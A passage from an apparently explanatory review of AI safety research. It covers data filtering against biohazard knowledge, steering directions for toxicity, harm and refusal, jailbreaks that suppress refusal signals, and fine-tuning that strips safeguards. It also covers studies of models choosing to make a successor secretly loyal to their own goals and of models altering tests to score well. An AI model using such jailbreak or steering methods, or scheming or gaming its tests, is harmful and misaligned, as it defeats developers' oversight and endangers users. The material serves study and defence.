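Li and colleagues wanted a model that a developer can control, but what helps with that aim may make the vector condition harder to meet. If toxic training data gives a model a clear toxicity direction, the developer can subtract it precisely, but someone else could presumably add it just as precisely. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues only subtracted the direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which describes another steering method for reducing toxicity, acknowledges that the same mechanism could in principle amplify it.

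Entanglement may even partly protect a model, as it did with extended refusals. Adding a badly entangled toxicity direction would also disturb grammar, topic and much else, so a rater who counts only coherent harmful text would count less of the output. Training on 4chan would remove some of that protection by reducing the entanglement.

With an open-weight model, an attacker does not need to add anything. The low toxicity scores depend on steering applied each time the model runs, and anyone with the weights can run it without the steering. The unsteered model is more toxic than the clean model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers does not have this problem and could reasonably prefer to train on the toxic data. However, the clean model can also write toxic text. It scored 41.4 on ToxiGen even though it was trained without any 4chan posts.

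### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The case for filtering is stronger for hazardous science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. The researchers, from the open-source AI group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless laboratory biology, as a substitute for real weapons information.

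The filter removed every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Many of these must have been ordinary biology. In one version, a classifier therefore checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

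WMDP-Bio is a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version, in which they measure the probability the model gives to each answer without showing it the other options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for a general audience, mentions a slight drop on MMLU with the stricter filter.

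The effects of filtering also persisted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The models learned some of the material but still did noticeably worse than a model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, failed after much less fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it, though the filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same articles.

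The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be the harder thing to obtain, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Document filtering also did less well in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, where it was only somewhat harder to undo than RMU. The two experiments cover different subjects and use different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of filtering depends heavily on what the filter catches.

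Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance, which the researchers report as a 33% reduction. Tests of prose, computer code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant drop. The effect is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, and left that to later work.

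Chen and colleagues also compared ways to recognise dangerous documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. But when the larger model checked what the smaller one flagged, the resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Another method used a language model specialised in weapons text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary one did. Like the guide Krause and colleagues built, this method depends on being able to generate the text it is meant to exclude.

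The filters developers actually use may be less specific than either of these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" material, followed by separate safety training. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future versions.

### When the information is in the input

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, with and without the abstract. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than chance, but with it they answered almost as well as the unfiltered model.

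This is encouraging for receive-side understanding, because the filter removed the facts but not the model's ability to follow a passage about them. But the output condition could fail when the context contains the information the model lacks, and a model connected to a search engine could find such a passage by itself. The researchers point out that a user with the same search engine could find it too, which limits how much help the model adds. They also see a possible advantage for companies that run models on their own servers. Such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it trusts.

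Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the added protection came from losing some understanding. The protection failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

The study also comes close to testing the vector condition. The researchers searched for changes to a model's activations that would make it answer many different questions correctly. These changes worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the questions were ordinary multiple-choice, but not on the harder version without the list of options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for choosing among options rather than knowledge of biology. That is plausible, because a small set of numbers can change how a model uses what it has learned but has little room for hundreds of separate facts. For knowledge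 of this kind, leaving the text out of the training data may be the most reliable way to meet the vector condition.

Removing harmful material from the training data is less reliable when a model can assemble the harm from harmless parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained without any unsafe pictures still produced some, at a rate of 23.1% when the training pictures were real photographs. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate. Images are only loosely comparable to text, but insults also consist mostly of ordinary words.

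### Ignorance of facts and failure to recognise harm

Li and colleagues recommend keeping some toxic text, while O'Brien and colleagues recommend removing dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both can be right. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model can get it only from a small share of its training documents, so filtering can remove it. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request are *propensities*, tendencies in how a model behaves, and they don't depend on rare facts. A model may have to understand a bad tendency to avoid it.

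O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for the second half is limited. They attacked smaller models that another group had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples could still get the filtered models to comply with harmful requests. But these models also differed from O'Brien and colleagues' own in size, training data and later safety training, so the kind of harm isn't the only possible explanation for the results.

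The distinction makes sense for people as well. A receptionist at a chemical company may have no idea how to make a poison and still recognise that a caller who wants to slip some into a colleague's coffee is dangerous. The distinction doesn't hold for insults, because someone who understands exactly why a remark would humiliate a particular person already has most of what they need to write it.

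For technical subjects, a developer might get a model that understands harmful content but can't produce it by removing the recipes from the training data and keeping the news reports, crime novels and safety advice that teach a model what poisoners want. Flagging documents that contain at least two terms from a technical list does roughly this, since a novel about a poisoner rarely contains two. But neither filtering study checked whether the filtered models could recognise a dangerous request. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, and both groups tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

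Later work offers some support for the idea that models need exposure to harm of the other kind. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received only safe text. The others also received examples of refusals and rewritten harmful documents, which kept the general information but explained why the material was dangerous. These additions began either at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it.

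Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt harmfully, so safe data alone did not make a model safe. The safest models started on the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training, but probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that started on that material earlier. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on text about harm, because the safe-only model's data also lacked all the refusals and explanations.

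Sam and colleagues also trained some models on harmful documents with a marker inserted at random places. While such a model writes, a program can drop any continuation after which the model predicts the marker, so the model's recognition of harm is used to filter its output. This worked best when the marked text was in the data from the beginning of training. However, anyone who runs the model without the filtering program loses the protection.

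### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Some training text describes the model itself or systems like it. The web contains many stories, news articles and research papers in which an AI deceives people or refuses to be switched off. TurnTrout argued in a March 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, that a model trained to predict such text may be more likely to adopt the bad goals it describes. Chen and colleagues raised a similar possibility in August and suggested filtering out papers that explain how an AI could deceive its developers.

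The first controlled test appeared in December 2025. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

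The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the goals the developers specified or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Of these situations, 2,671 were like those described in the artificial documents. The researchers took the other 1,503 from an AI safety textbook they had not used for the documents, to see whether any effect carried over.

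| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even with the bad ones still in the data. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues point out that in their good examples the AI often considers the harmful action before rejecting it. Those examples therefore present the temptation together with the reasons against it, while the filtered model's training data contains neither.

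All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one too, though not in every variant. This resembles the 4chan result, where the model with more bad material responded better to later correction. When the researchers added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

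The good examples lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and they did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. The behaviour test was also simple, since the models only chose between two written options. Those choices are weak evidence of what a capable model would do over a long task, and these models were too small for long tasks.

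The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about dangerous AI and so has an interest in the answer, doubts that the effect matters in practice. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect appears only when the stories are very prominent in the training data and little later training works against them. The gap between 34% and 9% after post-training is evidence against this view, but it isn't decisive, because the safety examples used there dealt mainly with toxic language and misuse by users, and hardly at all with deception or the pursuit of power. Training aimed at those might have closed the gap.

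A more basic objection to removing the discussion is that such a filter takes out most of what people have written about which actions by an AI are good or bad. A model in training can sometimes get a high score without doing its task, for example by altering the test that checks its work. A model that has never read about this trick will probably try it less often, but training rewards are imperfect, and some models will come across it anyway. A model that has read the discussion can recognise the trick as cheating, while one that hasn't may fail to, and may learn from the reward that its developers want this sort of behaviour. A model without this knowledge would also give poor advice to anyone who asked about the risks of AI.

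Tice and colleagues would add good examples, put the naturally occurring stories of misbehaviour in context, and filter selectively rather than remove all of the discussion. They would filter, for instance, text that explains in detail how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Their experiment measured which action each model chose, but not whether the filtered model could still say what was wrong with the other action, which the objection predicts it would struggle to do.

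## July 2025: models judge harm separately from refusing

A model that refuses to help with a burglary may have recognised the burglary, or it may only have learned to decline requests that look a certain way. The 2024 work on the refusal direction could not distinguish between these explanations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied requests where a model makes the wrong choice about whether to refuse. They used three open-weight chat models: Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters), Qwen2 Instruct (7 billion) and Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion).

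### Two positions in the prompt

A chat program wraps every user message in a template, which adds a few fixed markers after the request to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last marker, just before the model starts its reply. Both activations can contain information from the whole request through attention, so either could encode whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or both.

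With the markers after the request, the models refused 96% to 100% of a set of plainly harmful requests. Without them, Llama 2 refused 85.3%, Qwen2 81.3% and Llama 3 58.9%. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the request has ended.

To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that a model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by their activation h:

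s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. A request with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores +0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests.

Harm and refusal go together in both reference groups, so the mismatched cases are the informative ones. The models accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones that contained alarming words. Llama 3, for example, would not explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading in financial markets.

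| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by harm, and those at the last marker grouped by refusal. All three models showed this pattern, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also tested the positions between these two and just before the first, but the last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mismatched request fell on the correct side in every model.

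### The reply inversion experiment

The *harmfulness direction* is the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average activation at the end of harmless ones. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction averages about 0.1.

Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A refusal doesn't show whether the added direction made the model judge the request harmful or only triggered the refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task, *reply inversion*, in which these two effects lead to opposite answers.

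The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "No" therefore means that the request is harmless, although it sounds like a refusal.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Usual answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
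| Harmless | No | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly |

The model kept answering "No" when the refusal direction was added to a harmless request. If that direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have changed to "Certainly". The result is consistent with the direction only making the model more inclined to decline. The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction to judge requests.

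A model seems to distinguish several kinds of harm but refuse them all in much the same way. The researchers computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harm and tested these directions in Qwen2 on requests involving hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the direction for that category changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average of all categories. The refusal directions were more alike across categories. The one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction.

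One weakness of the experiment is that the two interventions were not exactly alike. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the request, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the question, because it had almost no effect when added only to the request. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly", which taken literally would mean that the model now considered them harmful. More likely, the vector just made the model more agreeable, in which case its answer doesn't purely reflect its judgement. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open how larger models encode harm.

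Later studies also found this separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it in five model families, but only at certain depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions overlapped strongly around the twelfth layer and were nearly at right angles in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

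### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning often leave the judgement in place

Averaging the score s over all layers gives each prompt a harm score at the end of the request and a refusal score at the last marker. Zhao and colleagues used these scores to examine three types of jailbreak in Llama 2. Two of them generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Prompts that used persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative as well, so the model apparently represented those requests as harmless.

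Chua and colleagues also found that jailbreaks differ in which signals they lower. Role-play lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, rewording the request lowered the harm signal and left refusal active, and disguising the request as computer code lowered both. The harm signal often returned while the model was writing its answer, partly because the researchers obtained the direction for this stage by comparing activations during harmful and harmless answers. This result shows that activations differ when a model writes harmful text, but not that the model could say what is wrong with the text.

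Fine-tuning had a similar effect to the first two types of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues used 50 to 400 examples to train models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, got a comparable result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests about cybersecurity. Probes on their late layers could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. The researchers fitted new probes after the fine-tuning, so the result shows that the models still contain information about which requests are harmful, but not that their original way of judging harm is intact.

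A model can also fail to act on the signal without any fine-tuning. In one experiment in *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at the twentieth layer already classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous, but the model still gave harmful answers to those 62.

These results help explain the 2024 experiments that removed the refusal direction. A model that no longer refuses probably still recognises many harmful requests as harmful but answers them anyway.

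### Latent Guard

If a model still judges a request harmful when it fails to refuse it, a developer can use that judgement as a filter. Zhao and colleagues' version, *Latent Guard*, computes the harm score of each request and flags the request if the score is positive. Setting it up takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It needs no second model, because the chat model already computes the activations before it replies.

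The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model in question.

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with added text | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
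| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its lead was largest on persuasion, although it still missed a quarter or more of those prompts. It also recognised most of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it could help reduce these refusals.

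The filter did much worse on material unlike its 200 examples. On texts that OpenAI compiled to test content moderation, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful ones, depending on the category. In the hate category, the texts it rated least harmful included one that blames capitalism on Jews. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. This fits the finding that models represent different kinds of harm along different directions, since a filter built from a few kinds will miss others.

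Unlike the examples, most of the moderation texts are also not clear instructions, which matters for receive-side understanding. Zhao and colleagues built the harmfulness direction from requests, so it mainly tracks whether the user is asking for something harmful. The shopkeeper who pastes in a veiled threat and asks what to do is making a harmless request that contains harmful text. A good filter should let the request through, and a good assistant should still recognise the threat. A single harm score cannot show both that the request is harmless and that the text is harmful.

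### Models that call a request harmful and then answer it

The gap between judgement and behaviour is also visible without reading a model's activations. Two months before Zhao and colleagues' paper, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested five open-weight models on 500 jailbreak prompts in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*. They asked each model whether each prompt was harmful, and separately let it respond as usual.

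| Model | Prompts it called harmful | Prompts it answered safely | Called harmful but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The last column matters most because it counts the prompts that a model judged correctly but still answered harmfully. The larger Llama model recognised far more of the prompts than the smaller one but answered fewer of them safely, so better recognition does not by itself produce safer behaviour. However, the researchers chose a jailbreak with a high success rate, and the gap between recognition and behaviour would be much smaller for ordinary harmful requests.

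Their defence, SAGE, consists only of instructions placed before the user's message. The instructions tell the model to examine what the request means and whether it hides a harmful task inside a harmless one, then to refuse with an explanation if it finds harm and help otherwise. Across six models and a range of jailbreaks, SAGE stopped an average of 99% of attacks. The share of attacks that did not lead to a refusal fell from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 5% for Gemma 2. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one to three percentage points in the three smaller models.

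Both halves of the instructions were necessary. On two difficult jailbreaks, the full defence reduced the share of prompts that Gemma 2 failed to refuse from 98% to zero. The share was still 84% without the instructions for examining the request and 87% without the instructions for responding, so asking Gemma 2 to look for harm did little unless it was also told what to do when it found some. The tests did not include attacks designed specifically against SAGE, and they measured helpfulness mostly on ordinary questions rather than on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

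Ding and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the models process prompts. Jailbreaks moved a prompt's activations away from those of harmful requests and toward those of harmless ones. Adding the question about harm moved them back. The question also changed which words most affected the output. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the 15 most influential words covered 33% of the original harmful request when the models judged harm and 16% when they answered the prompt.

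These measurements leave some doubt about whether the model had judged the prompt before it was asked about it, because the question may have drawn attention to the harmful words and so created the judgement. Ding and colleagues also took their activations from the last token of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, that position mainly encodes whether the model is about to refuse, so a shift toward the harmless side there may mean only that the model was about to comply. Measuring activations for the same prompts at the end of the request would help settle this.

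Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both before and during the reply. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. The method did little against requests disguised as code, whose success rate in Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. These requests produce hardly any harm signal that training could connect to refusal.

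### The measured understanding depends on the test

So far, the evidence that models recognize harm has come from their activations and their answers to yes/no questions. The results depend partly on the method, so other tests can lead to a different conclusion about what the same model understands.

Probes can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections they were trained on, but often failed on other collections. One probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar test set. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on new requests from the training collections.

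The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When the researchers phrased the same harmless requests differently, accuracy rose to at least 82.7%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these collections are usually worded.

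This criticism applies to the probes in Tian and colleagues' work, which were trained and tested on requests from a single collection. It applies less to the harmfulness direction, because steering the model along that direction changed its answers to a question about harm. Latent Guard also correctly classified most of the harmless XSTest requests that the models themselves had gotten wrong. But its poor results on the moderation texts suggest that it too depends partly on the style of its examples.

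With yes/no questions, the refusal direction can push the answer toward "No" or "Certainly" whatever the request. The question may also prompt a judgement the model would not otherwise have made. Results can also conflict. Ding and colleagues found that models judge jailbreak prompts better than they answer them, but on SG-Bench, a 2024 set of safety tests, most models did worse when they had to choose the safe option than when they wrote a response.

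Multiple-choice tests can hide refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from the 3,668 questions of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test used in the filtering studies. They gave the original and open-ended versions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended questions, and Qwen about 1%. With the options, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time without them. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

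Llama refused less often mainly because it was told to reply with a single letter. On 154 questions that it usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability that its reply began like a refusal was around 0.5 when it saw the options, and fell to about 0.05 when it was also told to reply with a single letter. In the multiple-choice version, the correct letter became likely fairly suddenly between layers 15 and 18, while in the open-ended version signs of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter raised the probability of a refusal slightly, from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. This did not work in Qwen, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

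A correct letter is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but only weak evidence of whether it would refuse to explain the same thing in words. This makes WMDP suitable for the filtering studies, which used it to measure knowledge. The same score would be a poor measure of safe behaviour. Nor would it measure the ability to write well, because choosing the right option from four is much easier than producing a correct explanation from scratch.

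Refusal also depends on the kind of output the model can produce. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models that could take actions through software tools. Even when instructions stressed safety, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in its text while carrying out the forbidden action. Counting only the refusals in the text would overstate how safe these models are.

Having a model explain harmful texts in its own words is the most demanding test of understanding, and these studies used it least. SAGE has the model give a reason for each refusal, but Ding and colleagues scored whether it refused and how harmful the response was, not whether the reason was right. To show that a model has kept its understanding, researchers should have it explain harmful texts, including politely worded ones, and have people grade the explanations.

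### Recognition, refusal and the ability to write

Latent Guard, SAGE and the training by Chua and colleagues are all meant to make a model refuse requests it judges harmful. They make a model answer fewer harmful requests (g in the earlier formula), but they are not designed to make the answers it does give less harmful (h). Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo their defence, which suggests that the model had kept the ability to write harmful answers.

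The experiments show that a model can write harmful text with little sign of having recognised the request as harmful. Requests disguised as code produced little harm signal before the answer and only a moderate one during it, and some still succeeded. A receive-side model needs the opposite ability, to keep recognising harmful content when it can no longer write it.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, but that doesn't show that recognizing harm is separate from writing harmful text. In GPT-2, a single toxicity direction served for both. Zhao and colleagues measured refusals and one-word answers, so their results don't show whether the harmfulness direction also affects what a model writes once it has agreed to a request. Testing whether recognition and writing are separate requires damaging a model's ability to write harmful text and then checking what it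 still understands. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning can impair harmful writing while leaving the underlying knowledge in place.

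## August 2025: giving a model an "evil" vector during training

Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from models that were reading requests. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, published on 1 August 2025, computes directions from a model's own replies. It describes how to find the direction for a character trait, such as evil, and how to use it to stop a model from acquiring that trait in training. Oddly, the method is to add the evil vector while the model learns. Online discussion of this idea produced the output condition and the vector condition.

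### Computing and using a persona vector

The method starts with the name of a trait and a short description. A program writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, and the model answers them all. The *persona vector*, v, is the average activation for replies with the trait minus the average for replies without it, as in the toy example about tone.

The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), using the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They checked the vectors by adding them to the models' activations. When they added the evil vector, the models began to write about unethical acts.

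A persona vector can also serve as a probe. The researchers gave the models instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured how far the activations pointed along the vector before the reply began. The evil vector was more active before evil replies, so a developer could detect the change in character before the model started writing.

The vectors can flag training data too. For each example, the researchers compare the reply in the data with the reply the model would have written itself:

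d = (activation for the reply in the data − activation for the model's own reply) · v

Here v has length 1. If the reply in the data scores 3 along the evil direction and the model's own reply scores 0.5, then d is 2.5, and training on many such examples will probably make the model more evil. The researchers tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest values of d showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples. This was still true after another language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

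These vectors are more relevant to the vector condition than the harmfulness direction is, because they come from replies. A model that could only recognise harm might still have a harmfulness direction, but researchers need a model that can write evil replies to compute an evil vector this way.

### Supplying the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Anthropic's researchers built several training sets that give models bad traits. One contained wrong answers to maths problems, and a model trained on it showed all three traits. They first tried subtracting the persona vector from the finished model while it was writing. This reduced the trait but also made the model less capable.

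They then tried *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data demand a trait level of 1. Let w be the level that the model's weights produce, starting at 0, and c the level that the vector supplies. Training then lowers a loss such as

(w + c − 1)²

Without the vector, c is 0 and training raises w to 1. If the vector supplies 1, the loss starts at zero, so w stays at 0, and the trait level is 0 after the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies only 0.5, training raises w to 0.5.

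Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, since adding the "evil" vector during training makes the model more resistant to evil data. The arithmetic explains why adding a bad trait can prevent the model from learning it, although a real trait is not a single number and a network can fit bad examples in many ways. According to Anthropic, the method maintained good behaviour with little or no loss of accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

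### The dispute over what it costs

Some readers were not convinced. One read the published charts as showing that steering at a strength of 1.0 reduced the evil score from about 90% to about 50%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. That would be a poor trade-off, but the reader did not say which of the two charts the figures came from, and one of them shows the vector being subtracted after training, which Anthropic itself reports makes the model less capable.

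Another reader suspected that the method would do more damage on good data. In the toy example, the correct level for good data is 0, so if the vector supplies 1, the weights have to learn −1 to cancel it. One of the researchers replied with a preliminary test on correct medical answers. They added the evil vector at a strength that had completely prevented the trait when the answers were wrong. MMLU accuracy was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 68.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.3 after fine-tuning with the vector. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% before fine-tuning to 4% in both fine-tuned models.

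MMLU mostly tests knowledge from earlier training, so it could miss damage to what the model is learning now. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Training on new facts can make a model hallucinate more, because it learns to state things it was unsure of. They applied each kind of steering just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

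| Training | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector | 37% |

Preventative steering was much better than subtraction, but it still lowered the model's accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination, but not on evil. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. But the method only partly suppressed the traits, and changed how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The table shows the results for hallucination, which was at least 89% in every model without steering.

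| Model | Hallucination, with steering | Harmful compliance, without steering | Harmful compliance, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and the steering mostly prevented that. But steering against sycophancy raised Llama's harmful compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why the traits were harder to suppress in Tang's experiments.

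### The receive-side objection

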